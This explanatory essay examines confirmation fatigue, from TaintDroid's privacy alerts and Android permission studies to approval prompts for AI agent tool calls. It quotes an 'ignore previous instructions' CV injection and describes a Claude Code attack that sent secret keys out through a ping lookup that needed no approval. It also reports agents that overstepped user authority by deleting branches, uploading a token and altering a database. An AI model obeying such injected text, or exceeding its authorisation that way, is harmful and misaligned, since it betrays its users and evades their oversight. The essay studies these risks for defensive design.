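# Confirmation fatigue: from TaintDroid's privacy alerts to per-call approval of AI agent tool use

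## Taint tracking, tool-call approval and the question of prediction

Approval fatigue, or confirmation fatigue, is the decline in scrutiny when people must answer many approval prompts. The term is now used mostly about AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages on a user's behalf. Many agents wait for the user's approval before each such action. Critics of this arrangement cite older security alerts, including those from TaintDroid, a research version of Android that tracked private data through apps and alerted the user when the data left the phone. They argue that people ignored or switched off alerts like these and will likewise approve an agent's requests without scrutiny.

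In 2010 Peter Gilbert, a graduate student at Duke University who had helped to build TaintDroid, was browsing a wallpaper app when a message appeared on the phone: "Taint: Phone Number, IMEI, ICCID". (The IMEI identifies the handset and the ICCID identifies the SIM card.) The app had sent all three to imnet.us, apparently a website in Shenzhen, China, according to *Researchers find phone apps sending data without notification* (Yeager, 2010).

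The other scene is from 2026. A developer is using Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, when a box titled "Bash command" appears. Bash is a program that runs typed commands. The box contains the command `npm test`, a short description ("Run the test suite") and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The command will not run until the developer picks an answer. Anthropic uses this prompt as the example in its documentation, and the request is a very ordinary one.

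### What taint tracking does

Dynamic taint tracking labels sensitive or untrusted data while a program runs and carries the label to everything derived from that data. Data receives its label at a source, such as the GPS receiver or the address book. If an app reads the phone's location, joins the coordinates to other text and saves the result in a file, the combined text and the file carry the location label too. A sink is a point where labelled data leaves the system or triggers an action, and on a phone it is usually the network connection. TaintDroid, which tracked data inside a modified Android, checked for labels there. When it found any, it recorded the kind of data, the app that sent it and the destination (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, *TaintDroid*, 2014).

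This filled a gap in Android's own controls. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, at installation, and users had to accept the list to install the app. The app could then read their location, for example, but Android did not show them where that data went afterwards.

Taint tracking could not determine whether a transfer was wrong, though. A map app has a good reason to send a location to a server, but the data carries the same location label when the server belongs to an advertiser. Somebody still had to look at the destination and decide whether the transfer was acceptable.

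### How an agent calls tools

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, often called a harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model replies with either a finished message for the user or a tool call, which requests a single action outside the model. The first call might be `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. The next call may edit the file, and another may check the edit. The loop ends when the model replies with a finished message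 instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that one such turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

An approval prompt appears after the model requests a tool call and before the harness executes it. In Claude Code, the harness enforces the permission rules, so even a misbehaving model cannot simply choose to skip them. Under per-call approval, the user must answer before each tool call, or each call of a given kind. Because the model requests tools in a loop, a single instruction can lead to dozens of prompts.

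### Why agents have approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, going beyond what the user authorised in order to finish the job. It may be mistaken about what an action will affect. An attacker may have hijacked it, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Most of the published examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour are of the overeager kind. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. In principle, a user who read the command first could have stopped any of these actions.

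Attackers hijack agents mainly through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Older attacks that mixed up data and commands had a clean technical fix, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have one.

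Tools make hijacking a model more dangerous, because whoever controls the model's next output controls whatever the model can reach. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Claude Code that used instructions hidden in a code file. The agent was told to read secret keys and pass them to `ping`, a command that checks whether a server is reachable. When `ping` looked up the server's address, the lookup sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly let `ping` run without it.

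Asking a person is the obvious check when the model itself may be at fault. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. It also recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found run-time approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026.

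Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 new sessions on several subscription plans would start with a permission classifier, a model that judges each tool call in place of the user and allows, blocks or escalates it. Users can still choose per-call approval, and Claude Code falls back to it when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so where users answer fewer prompts, those that remain may matter more.

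### What each answer does

Choosing "Yes" in Claude Code allows one command, once. The next prompt will appear as before.

Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" creates a standing permission, a rule that stops future prompts of one kind. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the rule is permanent within a project if it covers a shell command, but ends with the session if it covers file edits. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a narrower choice for Codex, where the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

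A rule's wording matters as much as its duration. In Claude Code an asterisk stands for any text, so a rule for `git log *` permits only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` permits everything Git can do, including deleting branches. Wang and colleagues object that "always allow" silently widens what the user trusts. The user approves the rule while looking at one harmless command, but the rule also covers commands not yet written.

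"No" blocks the action. If the user attaches a comment, Claude Code passes it to the model as the reason, and the agent carries on by another route. Without a comment, refusing a prompt in the main conversation stops the turn. Even when refusal is right, the user therefore has to type an explanation or restart the work, while allowing the action takes one keypress.

### A notification is not an approval prompt

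A notification is a message that something has happened, and it needs no answer. An approval prompt halts an action until the user allows or refuses it. TaintDroid's alert was a notification. According to Yeager, it arrived as soon as the user closed the app, when the data had already been sent. The user could then uninstall the app, or look up the destination as Gilbert did, but could not get the data back.

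This difference changes what happens when users are inattentive. If they ignore a notification, nothing further happens. If they ignore an approval prompt, the agent sits idle, so a user who wants the work done has to answer, and the careless answer is "allow". It is unclear whether requiring an answer makes users more careful, because the interruption ensures that they see the prompt but also gives them a reason to dismiss it quickly. A finding that people ignored TaintDroid's notifications would therefore be weak evidence of how they would answer approval prompts. Android's own permission requests are a closer comparison because they did require an answer.

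### Why people click "allow"

People who allow a request without examining it may be doing so for quite different reasons.

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. The user has seen the same approval box so often that they click the button before taking in the command, without having decided to skip reading it.

Deciding to save effort by not reading approval prompts can be sensible. In the blog post *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes being in the middle of a software release when Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time for permission to run `gcloud logging read`, a command that reads logs. The developer had already approved it several times in that session. Each prompt meant reading the command, judging it, approving it and finding their place in the release again. Someone in that position who stops reading may have decided, perhaps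 correctly, that avoiding a certain interruption is worth a remote chance of harm.

Justified trust rests on evidence about the agent or the setting. For example, the developer may have watched the agent run the same tests all week, or may be working on a copy of the project that takes a minute to restore. The difference between this and saving effort is small, but a user who is saving effort would read the request if reading took no effort, while a user with justified trust expects to find nothing wrong in it. Such trust can stop being justified without any visible sign. An agent that has behaved well for days may then read a page with hidden instructions, and the prompt that follows will look like all the others.

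Users may also be unable to understand the request. Christodorescu and colleagues argue against making users confirm every page a browsing agent visits, because users may lack the expertise or the patience to judge. The expertise needed can include knowledge of the project as well as of commands. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all files ending in `.tmp` from a project, which is safe or ruinous depending on how that project uses them, so a user who reads the whole request may still have to guess. This problem may be present at the first prompt, so it is not strictly fatigue, though the two look identical in a log of answers.

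These causes can affect the same person in a single afternoon, but they need different fixes. A new visual design might interrupt a habit, but it would not help someone who cannot read shell commands. Clearer explanations might help that person, but they would not help the developer at the fourteenth log request, who needed fewer prompts. Where trust is justified, there may be nothing to fix.

### Approval rate and catch rate

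The most commonly available figure is the approval rate, the share of prompts that users allow. A high rate is consistent with every explanation above, but also with users reading prompts carefully, because most of what an agent requests is harmless and should be approved.

If one of 100 prompts is harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses it and approves 99%, while a person who never reads the prompts approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by one percentage point, but only the first stops the harmful prompt. Reviewers with the same approval rate can differ just as much. Someone who refuses the harmful prompt and four harmless ones approves 95%, and so does someone who refuses five at random, with a 5% chance that the harmful one is among them.

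More generally, let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless requests the user refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

When harmful requests are rare, *h* is tiny, and *hc* can't exceed *h*, so the approval rate hardly changes whether *c* is zero or one. The rate depends mostly on how often people turn down harmless requests. Standing permissions make it even harder to interpret, because they remove the most routine prompts from the count.

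An approval prompt is meant to catch dangerous actions, and the catch rate, *c*, measures how often it does. In announcing the new default, Anthropic infers from a high approval rate that many users click by reflex, while granting that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. That inference is weak on its own. The company then measured the catch rate, which is more informative, by having an outside vendor show paid testers a clearly dangerous command and counting how many refused it.

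Catch rates are harder to measure. Real harmful requests are rare and nobody labels them in advance, so researchers usually have to plant them in a test environment, where people have less to lose than when working on their own files. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every harmful request, so studies should also report the share of harmless requests refused. People may miss harmful requests out of habit or because they don't understand them. To distinguish these causes, researchers can, for example, vary how many prompts come before the harmful one or ask people afterwards what they thought the command did.

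### The question

Does experience with Android alerts predict how people will respond when an agent requests approval, and which designs change the outcome? There is little direct evidence about TaintDroid's users. The evidence on permission prompts is much stronger, but it comes from a setting that differs from agents in at least one important way. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an Android app has a largely fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before installation. An agent has no such list because the permissions it needs change with the task. To comment on one issue in a project's tracker, it needs to open that page and write in one box, but it needs different permissions if the user then asks for a summary of the issue. The user has to judge requests that depend on a task set moments ago, and may have to do so all day.

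Some agent users are programmers, who can read a command better than most phone owners could read a permission list, so the Android record might be too pessimistic as easily as too optimistic. In either case, people will very likely allow nearly everything an agent requests, even if they read every word, so the prediction worth testing is about the catch rate.

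## How people responded to TaintDroid's alerts

TaintDroid was a research prototype, and its developers published mostly about apps rather than people. The evidence about people comes from a few small studies that used its tracking in different ways. Knowing what triggered an alert on the phone helps in judging these studies.

### From a GPS reading to an alert

Suppose a free card game asks for the phone's location to request local advertisements. Android's location service obtains the coordinates, and TaintDroid labels them there. Enck and colleagues stored the labels in a 32-bit tag next to the value in memory. Each bit stands for one kind of data, such as location or phone number, so a single value can carry up to 32 labels.

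The location service and the game are separate programs, and Android passes the coordinates between them in a message. TaintDroid puts a tag on the message, and every value the game reads from it receives that tag. After that, TaintDroid follows the data instruction by instruction, using a modified version of the interpreter that runs the app's code. If the game copies the latitude to another variable, the tag goes with it. If the game computes a value *a* from *b* and *c*, then *a* takes on the labels of both:

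tag(*a*) = tag(*b*) ∪ tag(*c*)

If *b* is a latitude and *c* is the handset's IMEI, *a* has both the location bit and the IMEI bit set. Overwriting *a* with a fixed number clears both bits. If the game saves *a* to a file, TaintDroid stores a tag with the file and restores the tag when an app later reads the file.

Finally, the game sends a web request over the network, which is the sink. TaintDroid finds the location bit in the outgoing data's tag and records the transfer, and the user gets a notification. In the developers' 2010 tests, one such request sent the advertising network AdMob a latitude of 47.66 and a longitude of −122.32 in plain text. Other apps sent the position in a binary format, so a search of the traffic for readable coordinates would have missed it. TaintDroid flagged both because it checks the tag, whatever the data's format.

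Enck and colleagues accepted some imprecision to keep the phone usable. TaintDroid keeps one label for each file and one for each array (a list of values held together in memory), so if an app stores a labelled coordinate and an unlabelled word in the same array, both come out labelled. The worst case was the IMSI, a number that identifies the subscriber. It begins with country and network codes that Android uses constantly for routine configuration, so labelling it spread the label to a lot of unrelated data. This is label creep, where labels spread to so much data that they no longer separate risky actions from safe ones. The developers turned off IMSI labelling for their tests.

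TaintDroid could also miss a leak, so the absence of an alert did not guarantee that an app had kept the data on the phone. It tracked data that an app copied or computed with, but not information that an app revealed through its choices. For example, an app could check whether the latitude was above 45 and, if so, write a 1 somewhere else. The 1 would carry no label, even though it revealed that the latitude was above 45. With enough of these checks, a determined developer could leak the whole position.

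### Thirty apps, tested twice

For the 2010 test, Enck and colleagues randomly chose 30 popular apps that could use the internet and at least one of the location, camera and microphone. They ran each app by hand and compared TaintDroid's log with a recording of the network traffic. The apps opened 1,130 connections. TaintDroid flagged 105 of them, and all 105 contained private data.

Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers without the user's consent. Seven sent the IMEI without disclosing this in a licence agreement, and two sent the phone number and SIM card identifiers. One app sent the phone's identifiers every time the phone started, and first did so immediately after installation, before anyone had opened it. TaintDroid's developers judged that 20 of the apps used private data suspiciously.

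When Enck and colleagues repeated the test in September 2012, only 20 of the apps still existed, and two of those would not run under TaintDroid. Eight of the 15 apps that had sent locations to advertising or analytics servers were still available. Three of them still did so, while the other five did not do so during the test. Three of the seven apps that had sent the phone's IMEI without consent still did, and five others now did too. Overall, the fraction of apps that looked suspicious was similar to that in the first test.

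These tests showed that there was plenty to alert people about, but they involved no ordinary users. The researchers operated the phones and read the logs themselves.

### When a correct alert is no use

Of the 105 flagged connections, the researchers classed 37 as clearly legitimate. Several were requests to Google Maps from apps showing the user a map of their own location. TaintDroid was technically correct to flag these, since the location really was leaving the phone. But more than a third of its flags were for transfers the user would have expected, and the user would have had nothing to do in response to an alert about them.

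The remaining 68 were unexpected, but a user would not necessarily know how to respond to an alert about them. In the 2012 test, for example, a to-do list app called Astrid sent address-book entries to an analytics company, but only when the user had put a contact's name in the title of a task. Enck and colleagues thought this was probably an accident. An alert reading "Contacts" would have been accurate, but it would have looked the same as an alert about an app copying the whole address book.

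Evernote, a note-taking app, sent the user's location and phone number to Google Analytics. Its sign-up screen linked to a privacy policy that covered personal information and geographic region but did not mention the phone number. Even after reading the policy, the researchers found it hard to say whether the user had consented, and someone looking at a notification would have had much less information.

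TaintDroid's labels also stay on data after an app has made it safer. In the 2010 test, an app for finding nightlife sent a hash of the IMEI, a scrambled version from which the recipient cannot recover the number. TaintDroid flagged it along with the apps that sent the number itself. The flag was arguably right, because a hash can still be used to recognise the same phone, but a user who saw only the word "IMEI" could not have known that this developer had been more careful than the others.

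Repetition makes this worse. Yeager reported that some apps shared the location as often as every 30 seconds. If each transfer produced an alert, an app sharing at that rate would generate 120 correct alerts an hour, and the user would learn almost nothing new after the first few.

### Three weeks of logs from twenty people

The earliest field study was by two of TaintDroid's developers and a colleague. Between November and December 2011, Jung, Han and Wetherall (2012), in *Enhancing Mobile Application Permissions with Runtime Feedback and Constraints*, gave 20 Android users a phone with an extended version of TaintDroid to use as their main phone for at least three weeks. The software logged what their apps sent, but participants saw the results only at an exit interview of about an hour, so the study did not test live alerts.

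Participants ran 223 apps between them, 129 of which sent at least one kind of private data off the phone. The researchers manually checked 257 pairings of an app and a kind of data and discarded 30 as false positives. TaintDroid had been perfectly accurate in the 2010 test, but it was not in everyday use with more apps and more kinds of data.

At the interview, participants guessed how often each app had accessed their data. The researcher then showed them the real figures, and 14 of the 20 were surprised. One person had installed GroupMe, a messaging app, and never used it, but the app had collected the phone's IMEI 1,732 times, about 80 times a day. The same person had expected the Weather Channel app to collect their location, but "not quite 7,000 times".

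Some participants accepted some data sharing. One assumed that free apps shared locations to make money and found this reasonable. Another called it a negotiation in which heavy data sharing seemed fair from an app they used a lot, but sharing by one they hardly used seemed unfair. But 13 participants were concerned about apps that collected data only to pass it on.

Six people said they would uninstall an offending app, and four said they would look for alternatives. Others named apps, such as Skype, that they needed too much to give up. All but one said they would like to see a history of which apps had accessed their data if it were easily available. The other person expected to be too busy to check it. Eight singled out their contacts as so sensitive that they would want to review each request for them. One of the eight said of the address book, "I want it to be asking my permission anytime".

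This is good evidence that people cared about the information when a researcher sat beside them and walked them through it, but poor evidence about whether they would have read alerts on a busy day. People who ask for a prompt each time may not foresee how many prompts they would get, which could be a great many, judging by the logs. The participants were also a small group from the Pacific Northwest, chosen because they used apps at least moderately.

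Jung and colleagues used the interviews to propose a more selective design, in which the phone's feedback would depend on whether the user was using the app, how often it sent the data and whether the data went to a third party. They also proposed limits on permissions, such as one location reading an hour for a weather app. Such a limit would allow ordinary use without asking the user, and feedback could focus on behaviour outside it. They had not built or tested the design, and they left open how to choose the right limit for each app.

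### Live alerts in the laboratory

*"Little Brothers Watching You"* (Balebako, Jung and colleagues, 2013) is the closest thing to a direct test of TaintDroid-based alerts. It describes a laboratory study of Privacy Leaks, an app that used TaintDroid's tracking to notify people the moment another app shared their data and could also show them a summary afterwards. The study had 19 participants and covered both features.

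The study provides little evidence about fatigue. Participants in a laboratory know that a researcher is interested in what they do, which strongly favours attention. Fatigue would show up as a decline in attention over days or weeks, on phones that people use for their own purposes.

### Messages on people's own phones

Chan's 2017 thesis, *Uncovering user-triggered privacy leaks in mobile applications*, tested privacy messages in the laboratory and on participants' own phones over a period of weeks. Chan's system ran apps automatically in advance, used TaintDroid and another detector, ProtectMyPrivacy, to detect when they used private data, and recorded which buttons and screens led to that use. A small app on the user's phone could then display a message on top of the relevant button.

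This improved the alert in two ways. The message could appear before the user pressed the button, when they could still decide against it. It also connected the data to a particular action, such as pressing "search", whereas TaintDroid's notification gave only the kind of data, the app and the destination. In the laboratory version, the message disappeared by itself after three seconds, so the user could carry on with little effort.

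Chan found that people who disagreed with an app's use of their data opened the app less often and used it for less time. People who had no objection had no reason to change, and Chan notes that other factors also influenced how well the messages worked. This counts against the claim that people pay no attention to privacy alerts. However, the study measured app use, not whether people read each message. Someone might read the first message, decide to avoid the app and never read another. That would be sensible when the same notification repeats, but dangerous with approval prompts, because each request may concern a different action.

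According to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021), the original version of ProtectMyPrivacy, for Apple's iOS, intercepted an app's attempt to read sensitive data and let the user allow or refuse it on the spot. It also showed what other people had decided. A later Android version let users set policies in advance instead of always deciding in the moment. A policy could cover a single app or a third-party library, a component that many apps include. A field study found that this greatly reduced the number of decisions users had to make.

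The saving makes sense because apps often share components. Advertising code from AdMob alone appeared in 360 of 1,100 popular Android apps that another team examined in 2010. One decision about AdMob could replace a separate decision for each app. But a drop in decisions does not show how carefully people made the remaining ones or answered the original prompts.

### AppFence: acting on the label without an alert

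In *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For* (2011), Hornyack, Han and colleagues presented AppFence, a modified version of Android with two ways to protect data without alerting the user to each transfer.

AppFence could give an app fake data. An app that requested the contacts might receive an empty list, and one that requested the location received fixed coordinates. AppFence computed a substitute IMEI that stayed the same within one app but differed between apps, so advertisers could not use it to link a person's activity across apps.

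The alternative was to let the app have the real data but use TaintDroid's labels to stop it from leaving the phone. When an app tried to send labelled data, AppFence discarded the message and either falsely reported that it had been sent or simulated a lost connection.

Interfering with an app can break it, so Hornyack and colleagues measured the damage on 50 apps. For each app, they wrote a script that pressed the buttons a typical user would press, ran it with and without AppFence, and compared screenshots of the two runs side by side. The table gives the results when AppFence protected every kind of data at once. In the blocking rows, AppFence also falsely reported to the app that its messages had been sent.

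| Control | No visible effect | Only ads missing | Less functional | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake data | 28 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Block labelled data to any server | 16 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Block labelled data to known advertising and analytics servers | 45 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Hornyack and colleagues point out that the last row, which looks best, offers the least protection. A developer could evade that protection by sending the data to the app's own server and forwarding it from there.

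Which general control worked better depended on the kind of data. Fake data worked well for data the user never sees. For example, a Dilbert comic viewer sent the phone number for no apparent reason. The app would not start when AppFence blocked the transmission, but it ran normally with a fake number. Blocking was better for data the user wants to look at, such as contacts, because an empty address book is useless to the user. With the best control for each app, 33 of the 50 apps (66%) could run without side effects.

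In the other 17, the feature the user wanted required the transfer. An app can't search for nearby shops on a remote server without sending a location, or find out which friends use a service without sending the user's contacts. In these cases someone has to choose between the feature and privacy, and more tracking can't determine which to choose.

AppFence could thus make many alerts unnecessary, but the 66% figure applies only if somebody has already picked the right control for each app. Hornyack and colleagues left that problem open, though they suggested collecting reports from users about which controls broke which apps. Their experiment used scripts rather than users, so it does not show whether people would have configured AppFence well or turned it off the first time an app failed.

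### Did people ignore or disable the alerts?

No published study appears to have measured whether TaintDroid's users came to ignore its alerts over time or switched them off.

TaintDroid never had many users whose responses could be measured. It changed Android itself, so people could not install it from an app store. They had to flash the phone, which means replacing its system software with a custom version. By 2014 the developers offered TaintDroid for four versions of Android, with instructions for downloading and building it. People willing to install it this way were probably researchers or unusually keen on privacy, so even a complete record of their behaviour would have been a poor guide to what most phone owners would do.

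The three small studies do not supply the missing evidence. Jung and colleagues showed people their data only after the three weeks were over. Balebako and colleagues showed live notifications, but only in a laboratory. Chan's study exposed people to messages for long enough that fatigue could matter, and some of them acted on the messages. Its result is the most directly relevant to the claim and points slightly against it, although Chan's messages differed a good deal from TaintDroid's.

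The belief that frequent alerts backfire is older than most of this research. Hornyack and colleagues describe how the Android team defended asking for permissions once, at installation, by arguing that repeated requests worked "to the detriment of security". Apple's iOS was already asking about location at the moment of access. The Android team's argument was reasonable, but it was a designer's argument about approval prompts rather than an observation of people using TaintDroid.

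There is good reason to expect that people would have tuned out TaintDroid's alerts. The alerts could be very frequent, many were about harmless transfers, and they arrived too late to prevent anything. This is an inference from how the system behaved, so presenting it as something users did would overstate the evidence.

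## Permission prompts on Android and in Chrome: surveys and field records

Far more people have answered Android's permission requests than ever saw a TaintDroid alert, and researchers have recorded tens of thousands of those answers.

### How Android's question changed

Early versions of Android asked the user to accept an app's whole list of permissions at installation. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, the phone has instead asked the first time an app tries to use something sensitive, such as the location, and the user can withdraw the permission later in the settings (Gopavaram, Bhide and Camp, 2020, *Can You Hear Me Now?*). Researchers call this ask-on-first-use. An "allow" covers every later use of that kind of data by the same app.

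Later versions of Android let people grant narrower permissions. Android 10 let them share their location only while they were using the app. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, found that two thirds of the location permissions people granted on Android 10 phones were limited this way. They also asked people who had just allowed a request whether they would rather have allowed it temporarily, and 24% of the responses were yes. Android 11 added a one-time grant for the location, microphone and camera, and began to reset the permissions of apps that had gone unused for months.

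A narrower grant protects the user more but usually means more prompts, because an app with one-time access has to request permission again. Automatic resets interrupt the user less, since they bring back prompts only for apps the person had stopped using.

### Who read the list at installation

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the original list with a survey and a laboratory study. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through advertisements inside apps. When asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17% of respondents included the permissions.

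Survey respondents may misremember whether they looked at permissions or exaggerate how careful they are, so the next month Felt and colleagues met 25 Android users in a coffee shop and watched them find and install a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers did not mention permissions. They noted whether each person looked at the permission list, and afterwards asked what had been on the screen. Of the 24 people they counted, four had looked, again 17%. Ten knew about the list but had not looked this time, and ten did not know it existed.

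Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. One participant had worried about location access at first, but stopped worrying because so many apps requested it. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings at the time, so this looks like fatigue, although the evidence is a few people's recollections.

Survey respondents also understood permissions poorly. Each was asked three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of the 302 who answered all three got them all right (3%). However, an answer counted as right only if the respondent ticked every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option.

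Some of the mistakes came from the layout. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 30 knew it let the app make calls. Errors like this make apps look more dangerous than they are. Felt and colleagues suggest that this probably reduces attention, because people have little reason to read each warning if every app seems to get dangerous powers.

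In the coffee shop, the researchers also asked each person whether a familiar app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of the 25 answered correctly. Android required a separate permission for sending texts, but users had to know that the permission existed to notice when an app lacked it. One participant who had done some Android programming answered wrong because he did not know whether texting needed its own permission.

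Even so, the list affected some people's choices. Five of the 25 could describe a particular time they had rejected an app because of its permissions, though two of the five understood very little of the list. In the survey, 57% claimed to have rejected an app for this reason, but that figure is less reliable because the question came after the permissions quiz, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

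The Android team had defended the single list as safer than repeated requests, but Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the list too. Asking less often was not enough to make people read. The list also came at a bad time, since users had already picked the app and could not see what it would do with each permission.

The coupon apps were ordinary ones from Google's app store, and the researchers had not planted a harmful one among them. The 17% figure is the share of people who looked, and someone who looked might still have accepted a malicious app.

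### Why Android could not ask every time

If a list at installation comes too early, Android could instead ask each time an app uses the data. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how many prompts that would take. For a week in late 2014, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android as their main phones. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day.

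Many of these were trivial, such as an app checking whether the phone had a network connection. The researchers narrowed the count to requests involving location, text messages and browser history, which earlier work had suggested were worth a prompt. That still left 11,598 requests per person per day. Of these, 5,111 exposed data, mostly about location, an average of 213 an hour over 24 hours, or one every 17 seconds.

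A phone that asked this often would be unusable, and Wijesekera and colleagues expected that users would quickly become habituated to the prompts. They later calculated that sending even a tenth of the decisions to the user would mean a prompt about every three minutes. Users would also often have been unavailable to answer, since 60% of all the logged requests came while the screen was off.

Ask-on-first-use eliminates nearly all these prompts by reusing the first answer for later requests. But someone may let a map app read their location to get directions and object if the app reads it again at night. Apps made three quarters of the logged requests with no visible sign that they were running, so users had little chance to notice such a change.

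To find out which requests people minded, the phones took occasional screenshots when an app used one of the sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, the researchers' software showed participants their own screenshots along with the data the app had used, and participants said whether they would have blocked each request. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one.

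Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% of those from apps running invisibly. They were also more likely to block requests they had not expected. Their most common objection was that the app did not need the data. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

This is good evidence that people have preferences a single yes or no cannot capture, but weaker evidence of how they would answer prompts. Participants judged the requests one at a time in a private room, with a screenshot to remind them what they had been doing, and no app stopped working when they said they would have blocked a request.

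### Predicting the user's answer

If people's preferences follow a pattern, software might learn it and prompt them only when its prediction is uncertain. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* with 131 people over an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone showed a prompt about a request an app had just made, and participants answered whether they would have allowed it. Frequent kinds of request were more likely to be selected. Participants gave 4,224 answers, 60% of which were refusals.

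They used these answers to estimate how well ask-on-first-use would have worked. For each pair of app and data type, they checked whether the person's later answers agreed with the first. They counted each disagreement as an error, whether reusing the first answer would have exposed data the person wanted to keep private or withheld data the person was happy to share.

The average combined two groups of users. Wijesekera and colleagues used the term "Defaulters" for the roughly 53% of participants who allowed more than 90% of requests or refused more than 90%. Defaulters' answers were not statistically significantly related to whether the app was visible. The remaining 47%, the "Contextuals", varied their answers with the situation.

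The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each answer. Its most useful inputs were how the person had answered similar requests, whether the requesting app was visible, and which app was on the screen. The name of the requesting app did not help by itself. The version that worked best started from other people's answers and then learned from the new user's answers to 12 first-use prompts.

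| Method | Median error, all users | Contextuals | Defaulters | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 75% | 56% | 94% | 0 |
| Ask on first use | 15.4% | 36% | 7% | 12 |
| Classifier trained on a random sample of answers | 7.8% | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Classifier after 12 first-use prompts | 3.2% | about 20% | close to 0% | 12 |

The reduction from 15.4% to 3.2% is impressive, but much of it came from people who nearly always gave the same answer. Prediction worked least well for Contextuals, who seemed to be judging each request. For them, Wijesekera and colleagues report that the best version made 43% fewer errors than ask-on-first-use, which implies that it still got about one answer in five wrong. The classifier sometimes had low confidence in its predictions for ten people, all of them Contextuals, and its median accuracy for those ten was only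 60%.

An error here means that the classifier's decision differs from the one the user would have made. If a user would have let a spying app read their messages, a perfect classifier would let it do so too. An app could also try to exploit the classifier by choosing when to make a request. The researchers tried the combinations of clues that an app could control and found no conclusive evidence that this would work, but they called the check preliminary.

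The 60% refusal rate should also be interpreted with caution, because participants read on their phones that their answers would not affect their apps. At least half of the Defaulters refused nearly everything, and the researchers expected many of them to become more selective if a refusal could break an app.

Prompts that offer only "allow" and "refuse" may distort the record of what people want. *SmarPer* (2017) describes another system that learned people's decisions from context, and it also let them "obfuscate" the data, giving the app only partial information. People chose this for almost a third of their decisions, and 73% of participants found it useful. Some people who press "allow" on an ordinary phone may therefore want the feature but object to how much data it takes.

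### Refusals on people's own phones

The best evidence on real prompts comes from people using their own phones, where refusing a permission actually withheld the data. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. A research app recorded each decision and often asked for the reason right afterwards.

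Participants refused 16% of 2,676 requests, and 49% of participants refused at least once. The most common reason they gave for refusing was that the app shouldn't need the permission (41%). Almost as many expected the app to work without it. Participants refused 43% of location requests from travel and local apps, but only 11% of those from communication apps.

When participants explained why they had allowed a request, 68% of the explanations included wanting a feature that needed the permission. In 10%, participants said they had wanted the permission screen to go away, and in 2% they did not know they had allowed anything. The last two figures are the most direct estimate of careless approval in the Android studies, but they are probably too low. Participants knew that the app might ask them to explain a decision, which could have made them more careful. Someone who had pressed "allow"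 without thinking could also have chosen a sensible reason from the list afterwards.

In a study by Bonné and colleagues, participants asked right after allowing a request said they minded sharing the data in 10% of cases. At the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions they were asked about, all of which they had already given to apps on their phones. The later questions spelled out what a permission meant, for example asking about photos where the original prompt had asked about storage. Some people had probably read the prompt without realising what they were agreeing to.

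Cao and colleagues ran a similar but much larger study, with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. In 30 days they recorded 36,152 decisions, 16.7% of them refusals. Among the nine countries they compared, the refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina.

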